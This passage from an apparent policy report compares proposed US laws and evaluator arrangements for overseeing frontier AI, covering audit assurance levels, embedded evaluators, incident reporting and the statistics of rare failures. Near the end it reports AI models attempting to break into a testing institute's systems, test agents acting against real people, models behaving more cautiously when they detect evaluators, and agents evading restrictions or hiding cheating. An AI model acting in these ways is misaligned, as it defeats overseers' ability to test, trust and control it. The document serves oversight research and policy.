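- On April 19, the provisional order expires unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, based on a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

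The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

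This is a strong power with a high threshold, "imminent" danger. In 1947 the secretary of the interior said he had not enforced the safety code at Centralia because an inspector's report did not use that word. An AI model's ability to evade control may also grow gradually, so that the danger never becomes imminent on any particular day. But a lower threshold would let a secretary shut down a company's main product on the basis of a disputed forecast.

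Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but the government would have no fallback if the secretary were unwilling to act.

### What changed in the November version

After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, asked for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill's treatment of state law was more divisive. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples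 of what the clause targeted.

A single national rule would spare companies from preparing several versions of the same report. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued that the parent draft would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. Bullock still considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

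### MONITOR and approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may proceed until the secretary finds a danger, so a model stays in use if the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, that model would stay unreleased, so developers would want to supply good evidence quickly, as *Certified Safe* predicts.

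Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed its new models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, initially limited them to a small group of trusted partners. The administration then approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July, according to the Center for American Progress. No statute required that approval. A licensing law could give companies published criteria and a way to appeal, which they lack when officials make requests privately.

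Approval before release, like Amodei's June proposal, would not cover models still in internal use, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act would cover them by also requiring tests before a company used a model internally.

### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and calls the proposal a minimum that states could build on.

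The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards. The secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which is a lower threshold than imminent catastrophe. A developer would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against third parties, so Hugging Face would presumably have had a clearer claim against OpenAI.

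Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, chiefly because it addresses AI that builds better AI. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grew, or how much computing power and other resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Nobody has much experience measuring capability growth precisely enough to enforce a limit, and a company might disagree with CAISI about whether it had exceeded one.

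Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their fees, but CAISI would need many more evaluators. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says the center's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. Split across roughly five frontier developers, the budget comes to $3 million each, far less than Anthropic alone expects to spend on its partnership with Accenture.

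Another problem is that the draft would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately but delay most of the other measures until 18 months after enactment. Even if the bill were enacted on January 1, 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. Some delay is unavoidable because officials would have to write standards and hire staff, but for the first year and a half the secretary could stop a model without having the new evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

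### Anthropic's draft and the court test

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

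The threshold in Anthropic's draft resembles the one in the July FRONTIER Act, but the model would stay available until the government won in court, whereas the Act would let the secretary stop it first and defend the decision afterwards. A judge is less likely than a cabinet member to favor a political ally, which was one of Amodei's concerns in June. But an imminent catastrophe is harder to prove than the "unacceptable risk" threshold he proposed then, especially when the company holds most of the evidence.

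| | Monitor | Who could stop a model | On what basis | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifier hired by the developer | Secretary of commerce | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Largely overridden |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifier | Regulator, by withholding approval | No release without approval | Stronger laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Secretary of commerce | Unacceptable danger | Stronger laws remain |
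| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator without a license | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |

### Private verification in California

States have begun to use private verifiers without waiting for Congress. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reported in September that California had just joined a few other states in adopting independent verification organizations. The Washington Examiner article describes the state schemes as voluntary markets for everyday but serious risks, such as a chatbot steering a teenager toward self-harm. Companies that join may gain customers' trust, but those with something to hide can stay out.

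By October, after Newsom's order, California also wanted mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Legislators were still learning what evaluators do. If Congress revived the override of state law in the July FRONTIER Act, California could lose the power to require such audits for catastrophic risks.

### An industry body modeled on FINRA

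Demis Hassabis's proposal would give the monitoring job to an industry-funded body like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. In July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An industry body could pay more than CAISI and hire faster, and compulsory membership would bring in companies that had refused to sign agreements with evaluators. But the first stage of Hassabis's plan is voluntary, so a developer could still decline to take part.

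In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think this form could work, depending on its design. They first compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too, so a public majority alone is not enough.

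Unlike FINRA, which oversees brokers, an AI monitor would have to keep dangerous technical information secret, because tests of a frontier model might reveal how to attack a power grid. An organization with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for foreign spies. If it classified too much, it could become an arm of the intelligence services that the public could not examine. If security concerns kept it from testing dangerous capabilities, an adversary might discover them first.

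The body would also need guaranteed access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time. It would need skilled staff, most of whom work for those companies. It would have to earn the trust of allied governments and of citizens who worry about jobs and privacy as well as weapons. The science of testing frontier models is also not settled. A certificate describes a model only as tested, and the developer may change it the following week.

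The article's first recommendation is to fund three tasks separately: defining "safe" and "tested," providing shared testing equipment, and carrying out evaluations. Only people outside the industry would pay for writing the definitions. AI companies could pay for the equipment, which every evaluator would use. This is stricter than the PCAOB's arrangement, in which one compulsory fee pays for both standards and inspections. It should make it harder for a company to buy influence over the rules, but someone, probably Congress, would have to fund the standards every year.

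### Evaluators sent by the White House

Leicht doubted that Congress would pass any of this in time, and proposed that the White House start by asking companies to admit outside evaluators. The evaluators would investigate incidents and keep a few people permanently inside each company, where they could read internal messages, examine logs and question executives. Outsiders had six days to investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but Leicht wanted the government to be able to send someone in for as long as an investigation took.

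Leicht thinks companies would agree because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock market listings by suing, while Meta and xAI would want to stay on good terms with the administration. The evaluators would report to officials but could not give orders, and the officials would decide separately whether to act. Later the government could formalize the relationship through contracts or an industry body, and eventually through a law based partly on the FRONTIER Act.

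Leicht prefers private evaluators to government ones partly because they already have the expertise and know the companies' staff. Another reason is that several parts of the government want control of AI policy, and an independent organization could work for whichever one won. He also objects to placing officials inside private companies, which he compares to the Chinese Communist Party's practice. The SAFE AI Act would place officials inside companies, but Congress would define their powers.

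The plan is quick, but it relies on the same informal pressure that makes current policy unpredictable. Leicht concedes that this pressure is probably not quite constitutional and that it concentrates power in an objectionable way. A president could use it against a company for political reasons, and the next president could abandon the plan. Leicht also worries about capture and admits that there are too few evaluators. METR came closest to being able to do all of the work, with Apollo Research some way behind.

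A version of the plan had begun by December. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

### Which capacity to build first

OpenAI's June blueprint, under which CAISI would test every frontier model but could not block any, raises a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan depends on steps OpenAI did not put in order. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release before a testing requirement meant much. Somebody would have to create a market of private assessors almost from nothing. Developers would also need to know when they would be liable for severe harm, because the plan relies on the threat of liability to enforce its other duties. With only about five frontier developers,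 the institute suggests, government testing might be faster and more independent than waiting for private assessors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53, takes that side. Its proposed federal framework says the government must provide the checks at first because an independent private market does not yet exist. Private assessors could gradually take over if a healthy market developed, but officials would keep the authority to act when the assessors failed. Leicht would instead start with private evaluators and perhaps create a government service later. Both accept that the private organizations are too small, but they disagree about whether expanding them would be quicker than rebuilding CAISI, which Leicht thinks lacks the administration's full trust.

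A more limited bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would postpone the question of authority. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Of the pending federal bills, it comes closest to putting insight before oversight. CAISI's findings could help it decide what limits to set if Congress later passed something like the SAFE AI Act.

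In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), many advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government should write those standards itself. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, so they did not think outsiders already knew enough. They wanted Congress to pass a single law that would require companies to admit auditors and give the government authority to set standards.

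That law will have to wait for the next Congress unless the current one passes it in its last weeks. Bills that have not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

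## Which features of the older systems carried over to frontier AI

While the federal bills are pending, evaluators are already working inside some AI companies, and the European Commission has legal powers over models that companies provide in Europe. These arrangements copy parts of the older monitoring systems in audit, aviation and nuclear power. The table lists six features of those systems, what each depended on, and where frontier AI stood on each in early December 2026.

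| Feature | What it depended on | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entry | A right that the firm could not withdraw | In Europe, a power to demand documents and access to models; in the US, entry by contract |
| Independent choice and payment | Money the firm did not control, enough monitors to choose from, and re-checks | Mostly missing, though some evaluators refuse payment |
| Protected incident reporting | A recipient who could not punish the reporter | Companies must report some incidents; staff have no equivalent of NASA's system |
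| Residence with rotation | A supply of qualified replacements | Voluntary residence at a few companies; nobody has tested rotation |
| Comparison across firms | A common yardstick, and firms that suffered from one another's failures | Occasional and voluntary |
| Someone able to act | Close contact between those who know and those who decide | The Commission can restrict a model; no US law on frontier AI gives an official that power |

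### Two plans drawn from other industries

In 2024, *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examined nine auditing regimes to work out which checks on AI a government should carry out itself. The regimes included aircraft certification, nuclear plant cybersecurity, company accounts and radio devices. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the checks were intrusive, a leak would be harmful and a few large firms dominated the industry. They left most radio device testing to private parties because there are too many kinds of device for officials to test them all.

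The study turns this pattern into a three-step test. An official asks how critical a check is, then who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and finally which type of auditor fits both answers. For example, evaluators might remove a model's safeguards and test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Stein and colleagues would give this job to a public body or to experts it appoints, because the possible harm is severe, the methods are not standardized and leaked results would be dangerous. Checking whether a company followed its own release approval procedure is closer to ordinary compliance work, which a private auditor could do under public supervision.

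By this reasoning, a government the size of the US or EU would need hundreds of staff for AI audits, since examining a single threat might take up to a dozen people. At $200,000 each per year, 300 employees would cost $60 million a year, four times CAISI's budget.

The study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the division kept people safe. It assumes that a regime works if it suits its industry. Aviation, for instance, ranks high for public involvement, yet the FAA had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

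Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors most of the work, including the most sensitive tests, and have a public body like the PCAOB set standards and discipline bad auditors. They argue that governments struggle to pay technical specialists enough and to keep up with the technology, and that using private auditors avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. Several contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

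A government that spends enough can hire people for this work, which partly answers the point about staff. By January 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical employees and £66 million a year. Private evaluators were smaller at that time, with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels," so that readers of an audit know how much to trust it. The levels range from the lowest, where the auditor mostly believes what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

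| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Outside tests of one system, some internal documents, the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | Deeper access to models, sampled records, interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
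| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could reach level 3 by early 2027 at best, and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

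METR's work at Anthropic has much of what level 2 requires, and its view of models during training exceeds that level. It falls short of level 3 because some information, including the models' architecture, is off limits. Apollo's access at OpenAI is harder to classify. Apollo can see more of the training it is studying than a level 1 auditor would, but level 2 also requires examining the company's wider practices, and Apollo says it sees only part of one model's training. The paper warns of "portfolio blindness," in which an audit is right about the best-behaved model but wrong about the company because a riskier model is running elsewhere.

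### Entry by law and by invitation

After 1941, federal coal inspectors could do little more than inspect mines and publish their findings, but mine owners had to let them in. In the United States, AI evaluators still need the company's consent to get access. The European Commission is in a stronger position, but its powers mainly cover documents and models. METR's team at Anthropic can also talk informally with employees.

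Such conversations may be more useful than documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. The auditor needs people who can explain which documents matter. In this respect, the voluntary American arrangement may be producing better knowledge than the European legal one, but only for as long as the companies permit it.

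To discourage refusals, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. This works in finance because public companies need a clean opinion. An AI developer can release a model without any auditor's opinion, so an unfavorable one causes only some embarrassment unless customers, insurers or governments start asking for a favorable one.

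### Who chooses and pays the monitor

Frontier AI is furthest from the older systems' best practice in how evaluators are chosen and paid. Each developer picks its own evaluators and controls their access. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and engineers re-checked their readings.

The fund would be easy to copy. If a level 3 audit cost $4 million a year, auditing five developers would cost $20 million, about a tenth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend annually on its partnership with Accenture. A levy on the developers could raise the money, as the PCAOB's compulsory fee does. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from outside the company at level 3, but they do not choose between a levy, a fund run by a regulator and payment by insurers, because they found little evidence on how well these alternatives work. They wanted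 research to begin urgently, with progress toward a new funding model by the end of 2026.

Insurers would have a reason to pay for accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But some refuse to cover harm from AI, partly because they have too little reliable information about it, so they may not pay for audits until audits have improved.

Random assignment and re-checks would be harder to use in frontier AI. Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them at random, and an engineer could repeat a reading from the same chimney a few weeks later. Only a handful of organizations can assess a frontier model in depth, and two good evaluators may use different methods and reach different answers. Independence rules in other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. With only about five large developers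 as clients, an evaluator that specializes in frontier AI could hardly stay below those limits.

### Incident reports and the case for near misses

All the frontier disclosure laws require incident reports, but mostly only after harm has occurred. August, the auditor who found a university chatbot opening students' records, argues that this leaves out the events people could learn from with the least harm. She asks every new client for records of systems behaving in unintended ways, including problems staff caught before anyone was harmed, but most clients have none. The European Union's separate reporting duty for high-risk uses of AI would not fill the gap, because it does not start until December 2027 and would not cover harmless near misses.

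August proposes that the law require companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and give independent auditors access to testing environments as well as released products. She thinks countries are too afraid of falling behind to accept a pause, and that none of these rules would force anyone to slow down.

August earns her living from audits, and a university with no incident log differs from a frontier developer that monitors its agents constantly. But she also cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September 2026. If those reports are right, the leading companies already have many records, and the missing step is sharing them with someone outside. NASA's analysts receive more than 10,000 reports in a typical month, so the volume should be manageable.

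It is less clear that AI has the condition that made NASA's system work, which was that pilots could report to a body with no power over their licenses. An AI engineer has no license to lose and is more likely to fear their employer. A confidential system for AI staff would therefore have to protect them from dismissal, and California's new whistleblower protections exclude most of them. Reporters' identities would also be harder to hide, because few people work on any one part of a training run.

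Some of the most candid public reports have come from AISI, which is itself a monitor. During a hacking test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI still published it. In August 2026 the institute reported a more serious event, in which its test agents had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened agents' internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests before resuming most of its work. A public body may find it easier than a company to publish such reports, because it has no customers to lose.

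### Staying long enough without staying too long

Embedded evaluators resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors more closely than any earlier AI monitors did, and they attract the same criticism. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo worries that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticize them.

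Nuclear inspectors must leave a site after seven years. METR's team had been at Anthropic for about seven weeks by early December, and OpenAI's pilots will last months at most, so for now these evaluators are more likely to leave before they understand the company than to become too attached to it. Rotation would also require enough staff to replace those who leave. The nuclear regulator has about 150 resident inspectors, whereas Apollo's six people at OpenAI would have been at least 30% of Apollo's staff in January.

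Rotation also creates a confidentiality problem that nuclear inspectors seldom face. Most utilities do not compete with one another, but Anthropic and OpenAI do, and an evaluator who moved between them would know both companies' secrets. Anthropic's contract therefore separates METR's team from its colleagues. This protects Anthropic but makes it harder to use what evaluators learn at one company to improve safety at another.

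### Comparing one company with another

The PCAOB publishes each large audit firm's inspection results, and INPO tells utilities' chief executives how their plants rank. Both methods can embarrass the weakest performers. Frontier AI has had a few comparable exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a small-scale peer review in 2025, and METR examined four companies for its May 2026 report.

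AISI is well placed to compare companies because it has tested so many models. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that AISI has tested more than 30, but that its report presented aggregated results. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that protection varied across companies and that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The aggregated trends show that the industry can improve, but customers can't use them to identify and avoid the company with the weakest protection. AISI may have published less detail because companies give it access voluntarily.

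Frontier AI assessors also lack a common standard. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors make such different assumptions about threats, and score so differently, that comparing their results can be meaningless. The PCAOB can count deficiencies across firms because all auditors of American public companies work to the same standards.

INPO's other advantage was that a bad accident at one plant would have hurt every utility. A bad accident at one AI company may likewise hurt the others. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which a producer sold baby formula containing melamine, a toxic chemical. Thousands of babies went to the hospital, and buyers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade. But the utilities didn't compete for the same customers, as AI companies do. An AI company might hope to gain business from a rival's failure, and may act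 on that hope until a failure is bad enough to frighten every company's customers.

### Power to act on a finding

In frontier AI, as at the Centralia mine, different people have the knowledge and the authority. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the evaluators who examine models most closely work under contracts with American companies and publish what those contracts allow. The Commission can demand much of the same information, but it has to know what to ask for.

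AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it will help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not seek to mandate requirements. This keeps the companies cooperative, but someone else must act if they ignore AISI.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of a complete oversight arrangement. The agency reviews evidence before a medical device goes on sale, holds the maker accountable, and can order recalls or withdraw its authorization. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 devices that use AI. None used generative AI, which writes text or makes images, so the record shows only that one agency can combine knowledge with authority for narrow AI, whose performance its reviewers can still assess.

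### Tests without settled standards

Even a monitor with all six features would have to decide what to measure. PCAOB inspectors can check whether an auditor confirmed a debt with the customer, because the profession agrees that this is good evidence. There is no agreed equivalent for showing that a model is safe. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators have also seldom had more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days, while aircraft certification takes many months.

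Like oversight of frontier AI, company audits and reactor licensing began without settled methods, and both fields developed them through practice. But what they examined changed slowly. A nuclear plant that opened in the 1970s was much the same when an inspector returned ten years later.

An AI company may change a model's training, instructions, filters or access to tools within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates that lapse when something important changes. For example, if an evaluator approved a model that could not use the internet, the certificate would stop applying as soon as the company connected the model to it, until someone had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organization must seek an amendment if changes mean it no longer meets the terms of its approval. But AI companies make changes far more often, and nobody has yet agreed which ones are large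 enough to matter.

There are also too few people to do all this. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI in January 2026. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. The obvious recruits come from AI companies and often own shares in them. Banning these shareholders would leave too few auditors, so the paper proposes letting them assist with, but not lead, audits of companies they own shares in, provided they disclose the conflict.

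### When the model recognizes the inspector

A ban on warning staff about inspections, like the one at nuclear plants, would not help if the model itself can tell it is being inspected. Krywko describes a Transluce experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI company, though the differences were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the behavior harder to detect. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

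Chiodo recommends sampling what models do when they do not think anyone is looking. Steinhardt doubts that having people read random conversations would be enough, because this does not reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling could be combined with tests, so that the tests reveal dangers that have not yet occurred and the samples of ordinary work show whether the tests gave a fair picture.

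AISI's work in 2026 gives reasons both to use current oversight methods and to worry about them. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* combined a research review with 25 interviews of experts from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. The experts disagreed about whether scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's models. But they rely on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in text that people can read and having a limited ability to game tests. By December, after more tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

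Rost argues that this changes what disclosure can achieve. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician could check it if it were published, so forcing the company to publish would solve much of the problem. But if a frontier model adjusts its behavior during tests, publishing everything about it may not reveal how it behaves the rest of the time. Rost compared only six cases, was the only person to rate them, and acknowledges that the most advanced systems in the sample were also overseen by some of the weakest institutions. Weak institutions might therefore explain part of the pattern.

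### Twenty training runs and millions of flights

Safety regulators learn from failures, and frontier AI offers few complete examples. Suppose a developer has finished 20 independent training runs without a serious failure, and let *p* be the true chance of failure in each run. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

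*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A perfect record over 20 runs is therefore compatible with a serious failure in about one run in seven. The developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one in 1,000. Airlines operate millions of flights a year. By the same formula, five million flights without a crash would put the limit at about six crashes per ten million flights.

The result for AI is probably too optimistic. Successive training runs share code, data and staff, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent runs would. The calculation also assumes someone would notice every failure. If the developer's checks caught only half of them, the same clean record would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 28%.

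Nuclear accidents have also been too rare for regulators to estimate the danger by counting them. Regulators instead combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which engineers can observe separately. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates.

### What near misses can add

A training run produces much more evidence than its final outcome, which is the best reply to the 20-run problem. Developers record what models do during training, in tests and in everyday use inside the company. Those records can contain thousands of near misses to learn from even if no run ends badly, just as airlines learn from steep approaches without waiting for crashes.

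Suppose a company's agents try to get around a restriction 40 times in three months. The company changes its training, and over the next three months, with the same amount of work, it finds 12 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a fall that large is very unlikely to be chance. The company has learned something useful within half a year, even though it had no catastrophes before or after the change.

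But the fall from 40 to 12 could also mean the agents had become better at hiding their cheating. For this reason, AISI treats the cheating it detects as a minimum. An evaluator could plant known examples of bad behavior in the records and see how many the monitoring finds. If the monitoring found 90% of them both before and after the change, the improvement would be easier to believe, though planted examples may be easier to spot than a capable model's own attempts.

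Near misses are also only an indirect guide to disasters. After an air crash, investigators can work backward to learn which earlier incidents had pointed to it. AI has had no catastrophe, so monitors can't learn in this way which near misses matter most. They might spend their time on frequent, minor rule-breaking and overlook a rare event that was much closer to disaster. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers also track and report changes in the properties that make it possible to oversee models, such as readable reasoning. Few developers do this routinely, so monitors could lose some of their ability to detect near misses without anyone noticing.
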